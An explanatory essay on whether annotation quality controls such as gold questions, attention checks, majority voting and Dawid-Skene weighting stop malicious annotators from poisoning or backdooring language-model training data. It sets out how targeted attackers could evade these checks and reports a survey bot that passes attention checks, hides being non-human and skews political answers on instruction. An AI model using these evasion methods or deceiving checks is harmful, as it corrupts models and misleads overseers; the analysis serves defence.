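# Whether quality control against sloppy annotators also defends against deliberate data poisoning

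## What do annotation quality controls check, and how does poisoning differ from sloppy work?

Data annotators label, compare and write the examples from which an AI model learns. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to do this work, often through outside vendors. Developers and vendors use quality control checks to find careless, unskilled or spamming annotators and to raise the average accuracy of the data. In data poisoning, by contrast, someone deliberately alters training data to change how the finished model behaves. Annotators are well placed to do this because they produce training data. Developers already pay for quality control, so they may assume it also protects against poisoning.

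### From the annotator's screen to the model

Annotators label answers (does this one give harmful advice?), compare them (which of these two is better?), and write both prompts that a user might type and answers that a good model should give. OpenAI used all three kinds of work to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. They wrote example answers, ranked between four and nine machine answers to the same prompt, and marked answers for faults such as violent content. They also wrote prompts for the earliest versions. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person ranking one set of answers could add 36 records to the training set.

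The work has since become more specialised. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders, lawyers and journalists who write complex prompts and grade models' reasoning for platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a student who set mathematics problems for Outlier, marked the first wrong line in a model's reasoning and supplied the correct step. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt.

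This output reaches the model by several routes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the written answers, so an annotator's text acts on the model directly. Comparisons usually take a longer way round. The developer first trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, and then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out, the standard reward model treats the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ as

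$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, and a reversed choice pushes them the opposite way. Direct preference training leaves out the reward model and adjusts the main model itself, so that it favours the chosen answer over the rejected one.

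### The usual checks

Most of the controls come from crowdsourcing, the practice of handing small tasks to many online workers.

- Entry tests: a candidate answers sample questions or sits an interview before getting paid work.
- Gold questions: items with a known answer, mixed into the work, measure each annotator's accuracy.
- Repeated labelling: several people judge the same item, and the developer combines their answers into one label (aggregation).
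- Agreement rates: the developer counts how often an annotator gives the same answer as colleagues or a reviewer.
- Timing checks: logs show who finishes faster than a person could read.
- Reviewer sampling: a supervisor rereads a random handful of each annotator's items.
- Automated text scoring: software grades written prompts and answers, for fluency or relevance say, and drops the worst.

*VQA Therapy* (2023), a dataset of answers to questions about pictures, shows what such checks can achieve when they go well. The researchers reviewed ten random submissions from each of 20 crowdworkers, sent feedback, and repeated the process. They found no issues with 12 workers in the first review, 18 in the second and all 20 in the third. They continued to monitor each worker's mean time per task and how often each chose certain options. The gains came from workers who wanted to do the task properly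 but had misunderstood part of it.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They rated most of the quality management as good or excellent and about 30% as subpar. They also point out that agreement rates and aggregation rarely apply to written text, because two people asked to write an answer will not write the same one. Quality control for written text therefore depends mostly on entry tests, reviewers and software, even though writing is the annotation task that feeds most directly into the model.

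AI companies also differ on how strict to be. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a screening test. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work in its 2022 data collection but did not otherwise filter on agreement. It picked annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, hoping that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked set.

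Nearly all the checks on annotators produce an average over each person's work, such as percent correct on gold items, percent agreement, or mean seconds per task. Averages make sense for a developer who wants to improve the data overall, because they help identify annotators whose work is generally poor.

### Four reasons for a wrong or unusual label

Careless annotators make mistakes out of haste, boredom or fatigue. Developers often pay per item, which rewards cutting corners, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

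Spammers work for the fee and don't care what the model learns, so they submit whatever takes the least effort. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc magazine obtained, reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded a Scale AI project for Google with gibberish, wrong information and reasoning copied from a chatbot, and in many cases still got paid. So even crude spam can get through.

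An honest dissenter reads carefully but disagrees with the other annotators. Questions of taste, politics or harm may have no single right answer, and a control that removes outliers changes what the data express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency differs from dissent, but the result suggests how much the choice of whom to exclude can change a dataset.

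A malicious annotator chooses wrong labels or harmful text in order to change the model. Crowdsourcing research uses "malicious" more loosely. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends a technique for dealing with "malicious workers" and gives its benefit as avoiding wasted contributions, which is a concern about workers who cheat. Evidence that a check stops cheats is weak evidence that it would stop someone trying to change the model.

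Someone who poisons data deliberately may want to cause general damage, which makes the model worse across the board. Targeted poisoning instead changes the model's behaviour on one topic or input and leaves the rest normal. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that triggers in the research now range from single words to whole themes, so a backdoor can be hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning. It also lists stealth among attackers' usual objectives, meaning that the model should still perform normally on ordinary inputs. General damage is the easiest of these aims to detect from averages, because it needs many bad labels and lowers overall quality.

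How much an annotator can influence the model also depends on the job. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse the choices in a fixed set of comparisons, which affects the finished model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict. An annotator who also writes the prompts has much more control over the training data.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues included poisoning by individual evaluators among the problems with RLHF. They were concerned about open-ended conversations in which annotators could discuss anything with the model. An annotator could plant a backdoor by consistently preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appeared. They classed this as a problem of evaluators pursuing the wrong goals, and careless mistakes as part of the difficulty of overseeing a model well. They considered both tractable, meaning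 that better methods could address them without giving up RLHF. They also said that nobody yet knew how feasible the attack was. Researchers have since tried it in the laboratory, and *SAFER* (2025) summarises experiments in which altered preference data degraded, biased or backdoored models. However, editing a stored dataset does not test whether an annotator could get poisoned data past a vendor's checks.

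### Where the errors fall

The main difference between sloppy and malicious work lies in where the errors land. A careless annotator's mistakes are roughly independent of anything the developer cares about. Suppose a share $p$ of honest annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels comes from people who guess. The recorded share for A is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

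Guessing shrinks the margin between two answers but does not reverse it. If 80% of honest annotators prefer A and a tenth of the labels are guesses, the data show 77% for A, and the reward model still learns to score A higher. More data reduces the effect of this kind of noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish more generally between independent errors centred on the true preference, which average out as labels accumulate, and a persistent bias in one direction, which can survive averaging.

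An attacker biases labels consistently and chooses where to do so. They can put all their wrong labels on one topic, all in the same direction, and label everything else accurately.

Careless annotators do not guess purely at random. Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, for instance when many of them come to favour evasive answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and directionally biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the untested hypothesis that stressful working conditions might shift many annotators' judgements the same way. Ordinary annotation can therefore skew a model without an attacker, but poisoning involves someone deliberately steering the skew towards a chosen goal.

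An attacker can also be adaptive, meaning that they know which checks exist and behave so as to pass them. Tired annotators rarely know which items count towards their score, or care enough to find out, so they are no more careful on those items than on others.

### A running example

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons from 50 annotators, 2,000 from each, with one label per comparison. One annotator is malicious and wants to change the model's behaviour on a topic that covers 2% of the items. If the vendor assigns work at random, about 40 of the malicious annotator's comparisons will be on that topic, which is 0.04% of the dataset. A careless annotator who made 40 random errors in 2,000 labels would, on average, make fewer than one of them on that topic.

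Each annotator answers 100 gold questions in addition to the 2,000 comparisons, and an honest annotator gets 90% of the gold questions right. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that developers who judge workers by gold questions alone should set the number of questions to the square root of the number of labels. For 2,000 labels that is about 45, so 100 is generous.

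On ordinary comparisons, an honest annotator disagrees with another honest judge 27% of the time. This figure is supported by data, while the other numbers in the example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which leaves 27.4% disagreement, and a separate group of contractors agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons and with the researchers on about 73%. Those two figures are close, which is a fair reason to use the same disagreement rate for colleagues and reviewers.

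Other projects report agreement rates both above and below 73%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% on 119 examples, with half credit when only one of the two annotators called a tie. *HREF* (2024) reports an average of 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% by task type, although every annotator had a degree and an approval rating above 99% on the recruitment platform. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80%. Disagreement of 27% is therefore ordinary, and careful recruitment does not eliminate it.

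Annotators can also disagree with their own earlier choices. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) put 75 comparisons to the same ten participants again after three days, they picked the same side only 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer just slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every comparison has a right answer that honest people reliably find.

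Raw percentages also overstate how well annotators agree, since two people clicking at random between two answers would agree half the time. Klie and colleagues recommend measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If annotators choose each of two answers half the time and agree on 73% of items, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, just under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

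In the example, an honest annotator would disagree with a second honest judge on about 540 of the 2,000 comparisons. Each comparison has only one label, so the developer sees these disagreements only if somebody pays to have items judged again.

This developer needs to know whether quality control helps at all, by making a malicious annotator harder to hire, easier to notice or less able to do harm. A separate question is whether it can replace integrity controls, the measures meant specifically to prevent, limit or reveal deliberate corruption. An entry test that turned away nine in ten would-be attackers would help, but it would not be a defence, because one attacker is enough in this example.

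## Can a malicious annotator pass the checks with known answers?

Gold questions and attention checks compare an annotator's answer with one the developer knows. They are good at removing people who click at random or cannot do the task. A malicious annotator who gives bad answers on only one topic and works carefully on the rest can pass them, because the score usually covers all of their work and that topic is a small part of it.

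### How gold questions work

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform formerly called CrowdFlower. A new annotator starts with a quiz page of ten gold questions. Each later page holds nine ordinary items and one gold question that looks like the rest. To stay on the job, the annotator must answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right.

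*SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in different styles, used the same platform and the same pass mark. The researchers labelled a few clear examples by hand as gold questions. They revised or removed questions that workers kept getting wrong, and added new ones from items on which all three annotators had agreed. This keeps honest workers from failing on badly chosen questions, but it also means that the gold questions are mostly easy, uncontested items.

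If an annotator gets each gold question right with probability $a$, and the answers are independent, the chance of passing a test of $n$ questions with a 70% pass mark is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k \ge 0.7n} \binom{n}{k} a^k (1-a)^{n-k}.$$

For questions with two possible answers, this gives:

| Gold questions | Right answers needed | Random clicker (50% right) | Weak annotator (60% right) | Good annotator (90% right) |
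|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 48% | 95% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 38% | 99% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 25% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.004% | 2.5% | over 99.99% |

A handful of gold questions is a weak filter. With the minimum of four, almost a third of random clickers would pass. With 100, as in the running example, about four in 100,000 would pass, and almost no honest annotator would fail.

### Gold questions for comparisons

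Gold questions are harder to write for preference data than for photographs of dogs, because a comparison typically has no true label (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that gold comparisons should have a highly certain answer and the same format as ordinary ones. They used a reward model to pick such comparisons from existing preference data and tried them on paid participants from the recruitment platform Prolific. The gold comparisons were better than a standard attention check at revealing how participants behaved. Because gold questions need certain answers, honest annotators in the running example score 90% on them but agree on only 73% of ordinary comparisons.

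Liu and colleagues were trying to get annotators to make an effort. One version of their model uses the same mixture of real preferences and guesses as the formula for careless work above, and assumes that an annotator is equally likely to guess on every item. This assumption is reasonable for somebody who is tired or bored, and it lets the developer estimate the guessing rate from gold questions and apply it to everything else the person labelled. It does not fit an annotator who pays full attention throughout and deliberately reverses the labels on one topic.

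Liu and colleagues propose paying a bonus to annotators who pass the test. They find that extra gold questions help at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, slower than the exponential rate ordinary statistics would suggest, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. The bonus gives a lazy annotator a reason to work harder, but a malicious annotator can work hard on the other 98% of the items, collect the bonus and still poison the topic.

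### What the score shows in the running example

If the 100 gold questions in the running example cover the same mix of topics as the data, about two of them fall in the targeted topic. Suppose the attacker gets both wrong on purpose and answers the other 98 as well as an honest colleague would. The expected score is

$$\frac{98 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0}{100} = 88.2\%,$$

compared with 90% for an honest annotator. The standard error of an honest annotator's score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 100}$, or 3 percentage points. The attacker's expected score is therefore 0.6 standard errors below the honest average and about six above the pass mark.

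Raising the pass mark would not help much. About 30% of honest annotators would score 88 or lower by chance, so a developer who dismissed everyone with those scores would lose about 15 of the 49 honest annotators and might still miss the attacker. Each annotator would have to answer about 1,100 gold questions alongside 2,000 paid comparisons for a gap of 1.8 points to equal two standard errors. Even then, the attacker could close the gap by working slightly more carefully than average, because 92% accuracy outside the topic would bring their overall accuracy back to 90%. A developer who weights annotators by their gold scores would trust this attacker about as much as anyone else.

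Gold questions do limit an attacker who wants to cause general damage. If the attacker cannot tell which items are gold, deliberate errors spread across the whole job lower the score in proportion. An annotator who would otherwise get 90% right falls to the 70% pass mark after deliberately getting about 22% of the items wrong, or roughly 440 of the 2,000 comparisons. This limit is loose, but it would stop someone who reversed every label. The targeted attacker needs only 40 wrong labels, which is well below the limit.

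### Putting gold questions where the attacker is

If the developer knew which topic this attacker was targeting, the attacker would be easy to catch. Out of 20 gold questions on that topic, an honest annotator would get about 18 right and the attacker none. An attacker who reversed only half of their answers would get about nine right, and the chance of an honest annotator doing that badly is less than one in a million.

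But the developer has to guess which topic the annotator is targeting. If the data divide into 50 topics of equal size, asking 20 gold questions on each would take 1,000 questions per annotator, half as many as the paid comparisons. With the existing 100 questions, the developer could test each annotator on five random topics, but would have only a 10% chance of including the targeted one.

A cheaper way to find the attacker is to look at gold scores by topic as well as in total. Suppose each annotator answers two gold questions on each of the 50 topics. If an honest annotator has a 1% chance of missing both questions on a given topic, the 49 honest annotators would produce about 25 such double misses. An attacker who is always wrong on one topic would add another. Following up each double miss with 20 more gold questions on the same topic would take about 520 extra answers, on top of the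 5,000 already bought, and would probably expose the attacker. This calculation assumes that honest errors fall evenly across topics. In practice, people who know little about medicine will miss several medical questions in a row, so there will be more double misses to check.

So gold questions can do more against poisoning than a single pass mark suggests. However, the method works only if the attacker's target matches a topic on the developer's list and the attacker gets the gold questions wrong. An adaptive attacker can avoid both. For example, they could spread errors about one company across finance, travel and programming questions, so that no single topic looks bad. Because gold comparisons have obvious answers, the attacker could also answer correctly whenever one response is plainly better and distort only the close calls, where honest annotators disagree anyway. This would reduce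 the attacker's influence somewhat, because the clear cases in the topic would keep their correct labels.

A backdoor is even harder to test for. If the trigger is a phrase the developer has never thought of, no gold question contains it, so the attacker can answer every gold question honestly and score 90%. Adding more gold questions doesn't help unless someone already suspects the phrase. When annotators write their own prompts and answers, there is usually no known answer to compare the text with.

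### When annotators can tell which questions are gold

The calculations so far assume that gold questions are hidden. Checco and colleagues studied what happens when annotators work together to find them. They first published the idea in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) and added new experiments in the 2020 paper.

Gold questions are vulnerable because the developer reuses them. Having experts write or verify each one is expensive, so the set is small. Many annotators therefore see the same gold questions, while only a few see each ordinary item. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that workers notice and flag questions from a small gold pool when they come up again.

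Workers who pool their counts of how often each question appears can identify the gold questions, even when the wording doesn't reveal them. Under the Figure Eight defaults, three people judge each ordinary item, so a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions needs 6,000 ordinary judgements, or about 667 pages. If each worker completes nine pages, the job needs around 74 workers, and each of them sees 19 gold questions, including those in the quiz. A typical gold question then appears about 14 times, while an ordinary item appears three times.

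Checco and colleagues simulated this using records of two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. They assumed every worker used a shared tool that flagged likely gold questions. Once the tool had enough data, the simulated workers spent time only on flagged questions and answered at random any gold question the tool missed.

The first job had 29,594 judgements from 336 workers. Gold questions made up 12.4% of the question set, an unusually high share, and the researchers also simulated a more typical 4.4%. Average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% threshold in every case. With fewer gold questions, or fewer judgements per ordinary item, workers could finish in about a fifth of the original time by ignoring eight questions out of ten. The second job had 76,183 judgements from 230 workers, with 4.3% gold. Accuracy on its gold questions fell by 4%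 but stayed above the threshold, and workers saved about half their time.

These results depend on how many workers collude. If only 10% do, then by the end of the job they can at best know as much as a fully colluding workforce would know after a tenth of it. Checco and colleagues found that the time saved would be negligible. One attacker among 50 annotators, as in the running example, would gain nothing from this method. The results also depend on how the job is set up. In the running example each ordinary comparison gets a single label, so any item that two annotators have both seen must be gold. If all 50 annotators answered the same 100 gold questions, two of them could identify the whole set by comparing the items they had seen. If the developer drew each person's 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, two annotators would have only about ten in common.

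The researchers also tested how real people would use such a tool. They recruited 244 workers from 46 countries to read reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group had no tool, a second had a tool that flagged every gold question correctly, and a third had a tool that missed a third of the gold questions and flagged another third with low confidence.

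Workers with the accurate tool spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% in the group without a tool, and they took about the same time overall. After the first three pages, which the researchers treated as a learning period, accuracy on ordinary questions was 92.3% with the tool and 63.6% without it. The unreliable tool made no measurable difference. Checco and colleagues suggest that workers did better because they worried less about hidden monitoring, but say the result needs further corroboration. The workers were using the tool for the first time, and they knew the people running the task had supplied it, which might have encouraged them to behave well.

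Most of the countermeasures were expensive or ineffective:

- Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would cost an estimated 54% on top of what the developer had already spent on labelling. This assumes that producing gold costs more than four times the minimum wage and that the workers earn the minimum wage. It slows the tool down, but accuracy stayed above the threshold at 12.4% too.
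- Collecting more judgements on each ordinary item, which brings its frequency closer to that of gold, had a limited effect and also costs money.
- Showing the least-used gold question first changed accuracy by less than 2.5%, which was not statistically significant.
- Generating a fresh gold question each time would be close to ideal if the questions differed enough, but it needs careful design. The researchers did not test it.
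- Looking for people who rush through ordinary questions could expose some colluders. It could also penalise honest workers who are simply fast.

They were more hopeful about keeping fewer workers for longer, because fewer people would then take the opening quiz and each gold question would appear less often. However, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), a shorter account of the same research, notes that a few prolific annotators can bias a dataset. A malicious annotator in a smaller group would also control a larger share of the labels.

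Checco and colleagues studied workers who want to save effort. Their simulated workers would answer ordinary items at random, which adds noise to the data without steering the model towards a goal. The time savings are therefore weak evidence about poisoning, as is the good behaviour of the 244 workers, who had no reason to corrupt anything. The study is still relevant because it shows that developers cannot assume gold questions stay secret. An attacker who can identify them can answer all of them correctly, including any about the targeted topic. The attacker could also mislabel everything else and still score 90%, so the 22% limit on general damage would no longer apply.

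### Attention checks and software that passes them

Attention checks test whether someone is reading. *Security Protection and Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Pei and Yue, 2022) describes two common forms. One is a plain instruction, such as a request to click "Agree". The other is a long paragraph with a hidden instruction to ignore the question below and tick "none of the above". A malicious annotator is paying attention, so they will easily pass both.

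Software can now pass these checks too, which makes an attack easier because one person could run several accounts or label far more items. Most of the evidence comes from online surveys, which recruit from some of the same platforms as annotation projects. A program that Pei and Yue first described in 2020 correctly answered 75.65% of 115 attention checks from real surveys. They tried to defeat it by adding spelling mistakes and distracting sentences, but a commercial spelling checker fully corrected 59.7% of the misspelt questions, and retraining the program raised its accuracy on the questions with distracting sentences to 61%.

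Newer systems rarely fail attention checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built around OpenAI's o4-mini model, that fills in surveys as an invented person. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%, with no errors on 18 of the 20 checks. To avoid revealing that it wasn't human, it also declined 97.7% of the time when a survey set tasks that most people can't do, such as writing code in FORTRAN.

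In a separate experiment, Westwood instructed the program never to answer negatively about China. The share of responses naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. Another instruction, to favour the Republican Party, raised support for a Republican presidential candidate from 38.3% to 97.3%, while the party affiliations it reported hardly changed. This is close to targeted poisoning, because the answers shift on the chosen subject and look normal elsewhere. Passing attention checks, which have right answers, doesn't show whether someone is manipulating the answers to political questions that have none.

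An attacker does not need a large commercial model to do this. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three small, freely available language models on a single computer. All three passed the text and image attention checks in every survey they completed. They could not see the pictures, so they relied on descriptions and file names in the web page's code. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, accuracy on the image check fell to near chance. A small model that could process images still did well, but two others with the same ability never finished the survey, so reliability was still a problem at this size.

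Some newer checks do separate people from software. *Mission Possible* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. One of its tests, according to the project's *data quality hub*, asks participants to type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific participants passed, compared with 17% of agents, over 240 agent runs. This large gap may not last, since Westwood's program could already extract the sound and a still image every three seconds from a video. Celebi and colleagues also recommend recruiting in two stages, with a broad first study followed by a main study open only to participants who did well. This should improve the data, but an attacker who behaved well in the first stage would be invited back.

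There is less evidence that people are using such software widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study, funded by Prolific, of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. A detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them as probably not written by a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. In an earlier trial, the tool had identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not released the tool, so outsiders could not verify the result.

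The flagged responses were mostly poor. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When his team ran three AI chatbots on the same survey, the chatbots did better than the human participants on nearly all the quality measures. A developer selecting for quality alone would have preferred the chatbots' responses.

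## Does asking several annotators the same question stop a malicious one?

A developer who does not know the right answers can still check annotators by giving several people the same item and comparing their labels. If most of them are honest, they should outvote a malicious annotator. This works fairly well when the honest annotators agree, but they often split on close calls, and the attacker's vote then decides the result.

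### Counting votes

In majority voting, the developer keeps the label that most annotators chose, and every vote counts the same. Suppose three people judge each comparison, and each honest annotator independently has a chance $e$ of picking the answer that most honest people would reject. Three honest annotators produce a wrong result if at least two of them err:

$$P_{\text{honest}} = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3.$$

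If one of the three is malicious and always votes for the wrong answer, a single honest mistake is enough:

$$P_{\text{attacked}} = 1-(1-e)^2.$$

In the running example, two honest annotators disagree on 27% of comparisons, which is an average over easy and hard ones. Assume that an honest annotator errs on 5% of clear items and 27% of contested items. Two honest annotators would then disagree on 9.5% of clear items and 39% of contested ones, so a dataset with about 60% contested items would match the average. The chance of a wrong result is:

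| Labels per item | Clear item, all honest | Clear item, one malicious | Contested item, all honest | Contested item, one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% | 30% |

With three votes, the attacker loses about nine times out of ten on clear items but wins almost half the time on contested ones.

Extra votes also give the attacker more items to label. Suppose the developer buys three labels for each of the 100,000 comparisons from the same 50 people. Each person then labels 6,000 comparisons instead of 2,000, and the attacker sees about 120 on the targeted topic instead of 40. With single labels, the attacker causes about 33 more wrong results on the topic than an honest annotator in their place would. With three, the figure falls to about 25, so tripling the labelling budget removes only about a quarter of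 the damage.

The developer could spread the extra work over 150 people instead. If only one of them were malicious, the damage would fall to about eight wrong results. But hiring three times as many people also gives attackers three times as many chances to join.

An attacker who answered every clear item honestly, to do well on gold questions, would still cause about 21 of the 25 extra wrong results, because those come from contested items.

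### How often developers pay for several labels

Much preference data has only one label per comparison, so majority voting is impossible. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is an exception because two domain experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each one. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to test a training method, but kept only one of the four labels, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

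*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looked for data with several opinions per comparison. One dataset had four annotators per comparison, and another had three to five. In a third, most comparisons had a single annotator and only a small subset had more. The paper also notes that in many open datasets with a diverse group of annotators, each person rates a different set of answers.

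Cost is an obvious reason. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70 to annotate and took between ten seconds and five minutes. At those prices, the 100,000 comparisons in the running example would cost $10,000 to $70,000, and two more labels for each would add $20,000 to $140,000. Some of the Skywork annotators were the researchers themselves, who worked unpaid, so a vendor that supplies lawyers or doctors would probably charge much more.

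A developer could save money by buying extra labels for only a random sample of comparisons. This would measure every annotator's agreement rate, but it would correct wrong labels only within the sample. Voting doesn't help with prompts and answers that annotators write.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority voting gives a careful annotator and a spammer equal weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any true answers. They were working on errors in patient records, but the method is now standard in crowdsourcing, and labelling companies offer it as ready-made software. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents a version that handles any number of labels.

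The Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true label. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the table reduces to two numbers for annotator $k$: $\alpha_k$, the chance of choosing 1 when the true label is 1, and $\beta_k$, the chance of choosing 0 when the true label is 0. If annotators are comparing two answers, 1 might mean that the first is better.

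The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the formulas for two labels. Let $x_m^k$ be annotator $k$'s label for item $m$, and let $p$ be the share of items whose true label is 1. The first step takes the annotators' reliabilities as given and calculates the probability $\omega_m$ that item $m$ has true label 1:

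$$\omega_m = \frac{A_m}{A_m + B_m}, \qquad A_m = p\prod_k \alpha_k^{x_m^k}(1-\alpha_k)^{1-x_m^k}, \qquad B_m = (1-p)\prod_k \beta_k^{1-x_m^k}(1-\beta_k)^{x_m^k}.$$

The products run over the annotators who labelled the item. The second step takes these probabilities as given and updates each annotator's reliability by checking their labels against them:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_m \omega_m x_m^k}{\sum_m \omega_m}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\sum_m (1-\omega_m)(1-x_m^k)}{\sum_m (1-\omega_m)}.$$

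These sums run over the items that annotator $k$ labelled. The second step also resets $p$ to the average of all $\omega_m$. The software repeats both steps until the values converge, then assigns label 1 to every item with $\omega_m$ above one half.

It is easier to see what this does to a vote when an annotator is equally accurate on both labels, so that $\alpha_k = \beta_k = a_k$. Each vote then moves the log-odds of the result by

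$$\ln\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}.$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4. Someone who guesses is right half the time and has a weight of zero. Someone who is nearly always wrong has a negative weight, so the software counts their votes as votes for the opposite answer, which makes a consistent liar's votes as useful as an honest expert's.

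Weighting can also let one annotator overrule two. If two people with 60% accuracy vote for answer A and one with 90% accuracy votes for B, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the model gives B an 80% chance of being right. That's sensible when the third person is an expert, but it also lets an attacker with a good record outvote two honest annotators with mediocre records.

The attacker in the running example would have a good record. Given the error rates above, an honest annotator is right on about 82% of all items, while an attacker who is always wrong on the targeted topic and equally careful elsewhere is right on about 80%. If the model estimated both figures correctly, the attacker's weight would be 1.40, compared with 1.50 for an honest annotator. When two honest annotators with equal weights disagree, their votes cancel and the attacker decides the result, as in majority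 voting. The confusion matrix records errors by true label, not by topic, so the attacker's wrong votes on the targeted 2% of items are averaged with their votes on everything else.

Similar weighting can improve ordinary preference data. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators while training a model on their choices. It rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to the labels of the rest. A Llama model trained this way scored 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.7 under standard training. The benchmark compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and these scores are adjusted for answer length. The experiment included ordinary disagreement and no attackers, so it shows that the weights improve quality but provides little evidence about whether they protect against poisoning.

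### Attackers who build a good record

Miao and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene model by adding simulated attackers to three real datasets. In the first, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, giving about eight labels per photograph. In the second, 176 workers had judged whether the two product descriptions in each of 8,315 pairs referred to the same product, giving about three labels per pair. In the third, 85 workers had judged whether 1,000 tweets about companies were positive, giving about 20 labels per tweet.

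Some attackers labelled at random. Their estimated reliability was around 0.5, and they had little effect. Others always contradicted the result the honest workers would have produced. The model estimated their reliability as very low, which made them easy to detect and limited the harm they could do.

The third kind of attacker agreed with honest workers on items whose results it could not overturn and lied where the vote was close. Miao and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose labels that would change as many results as possible while keeping the attackers' estimated reliability high. When 5% of workers were malicious, the attackers had high reliability scores compared with honest workers. When 27% were malicious, they changed nearly half of the results in the smile dataset, while the two cruder attacks had very little effect.

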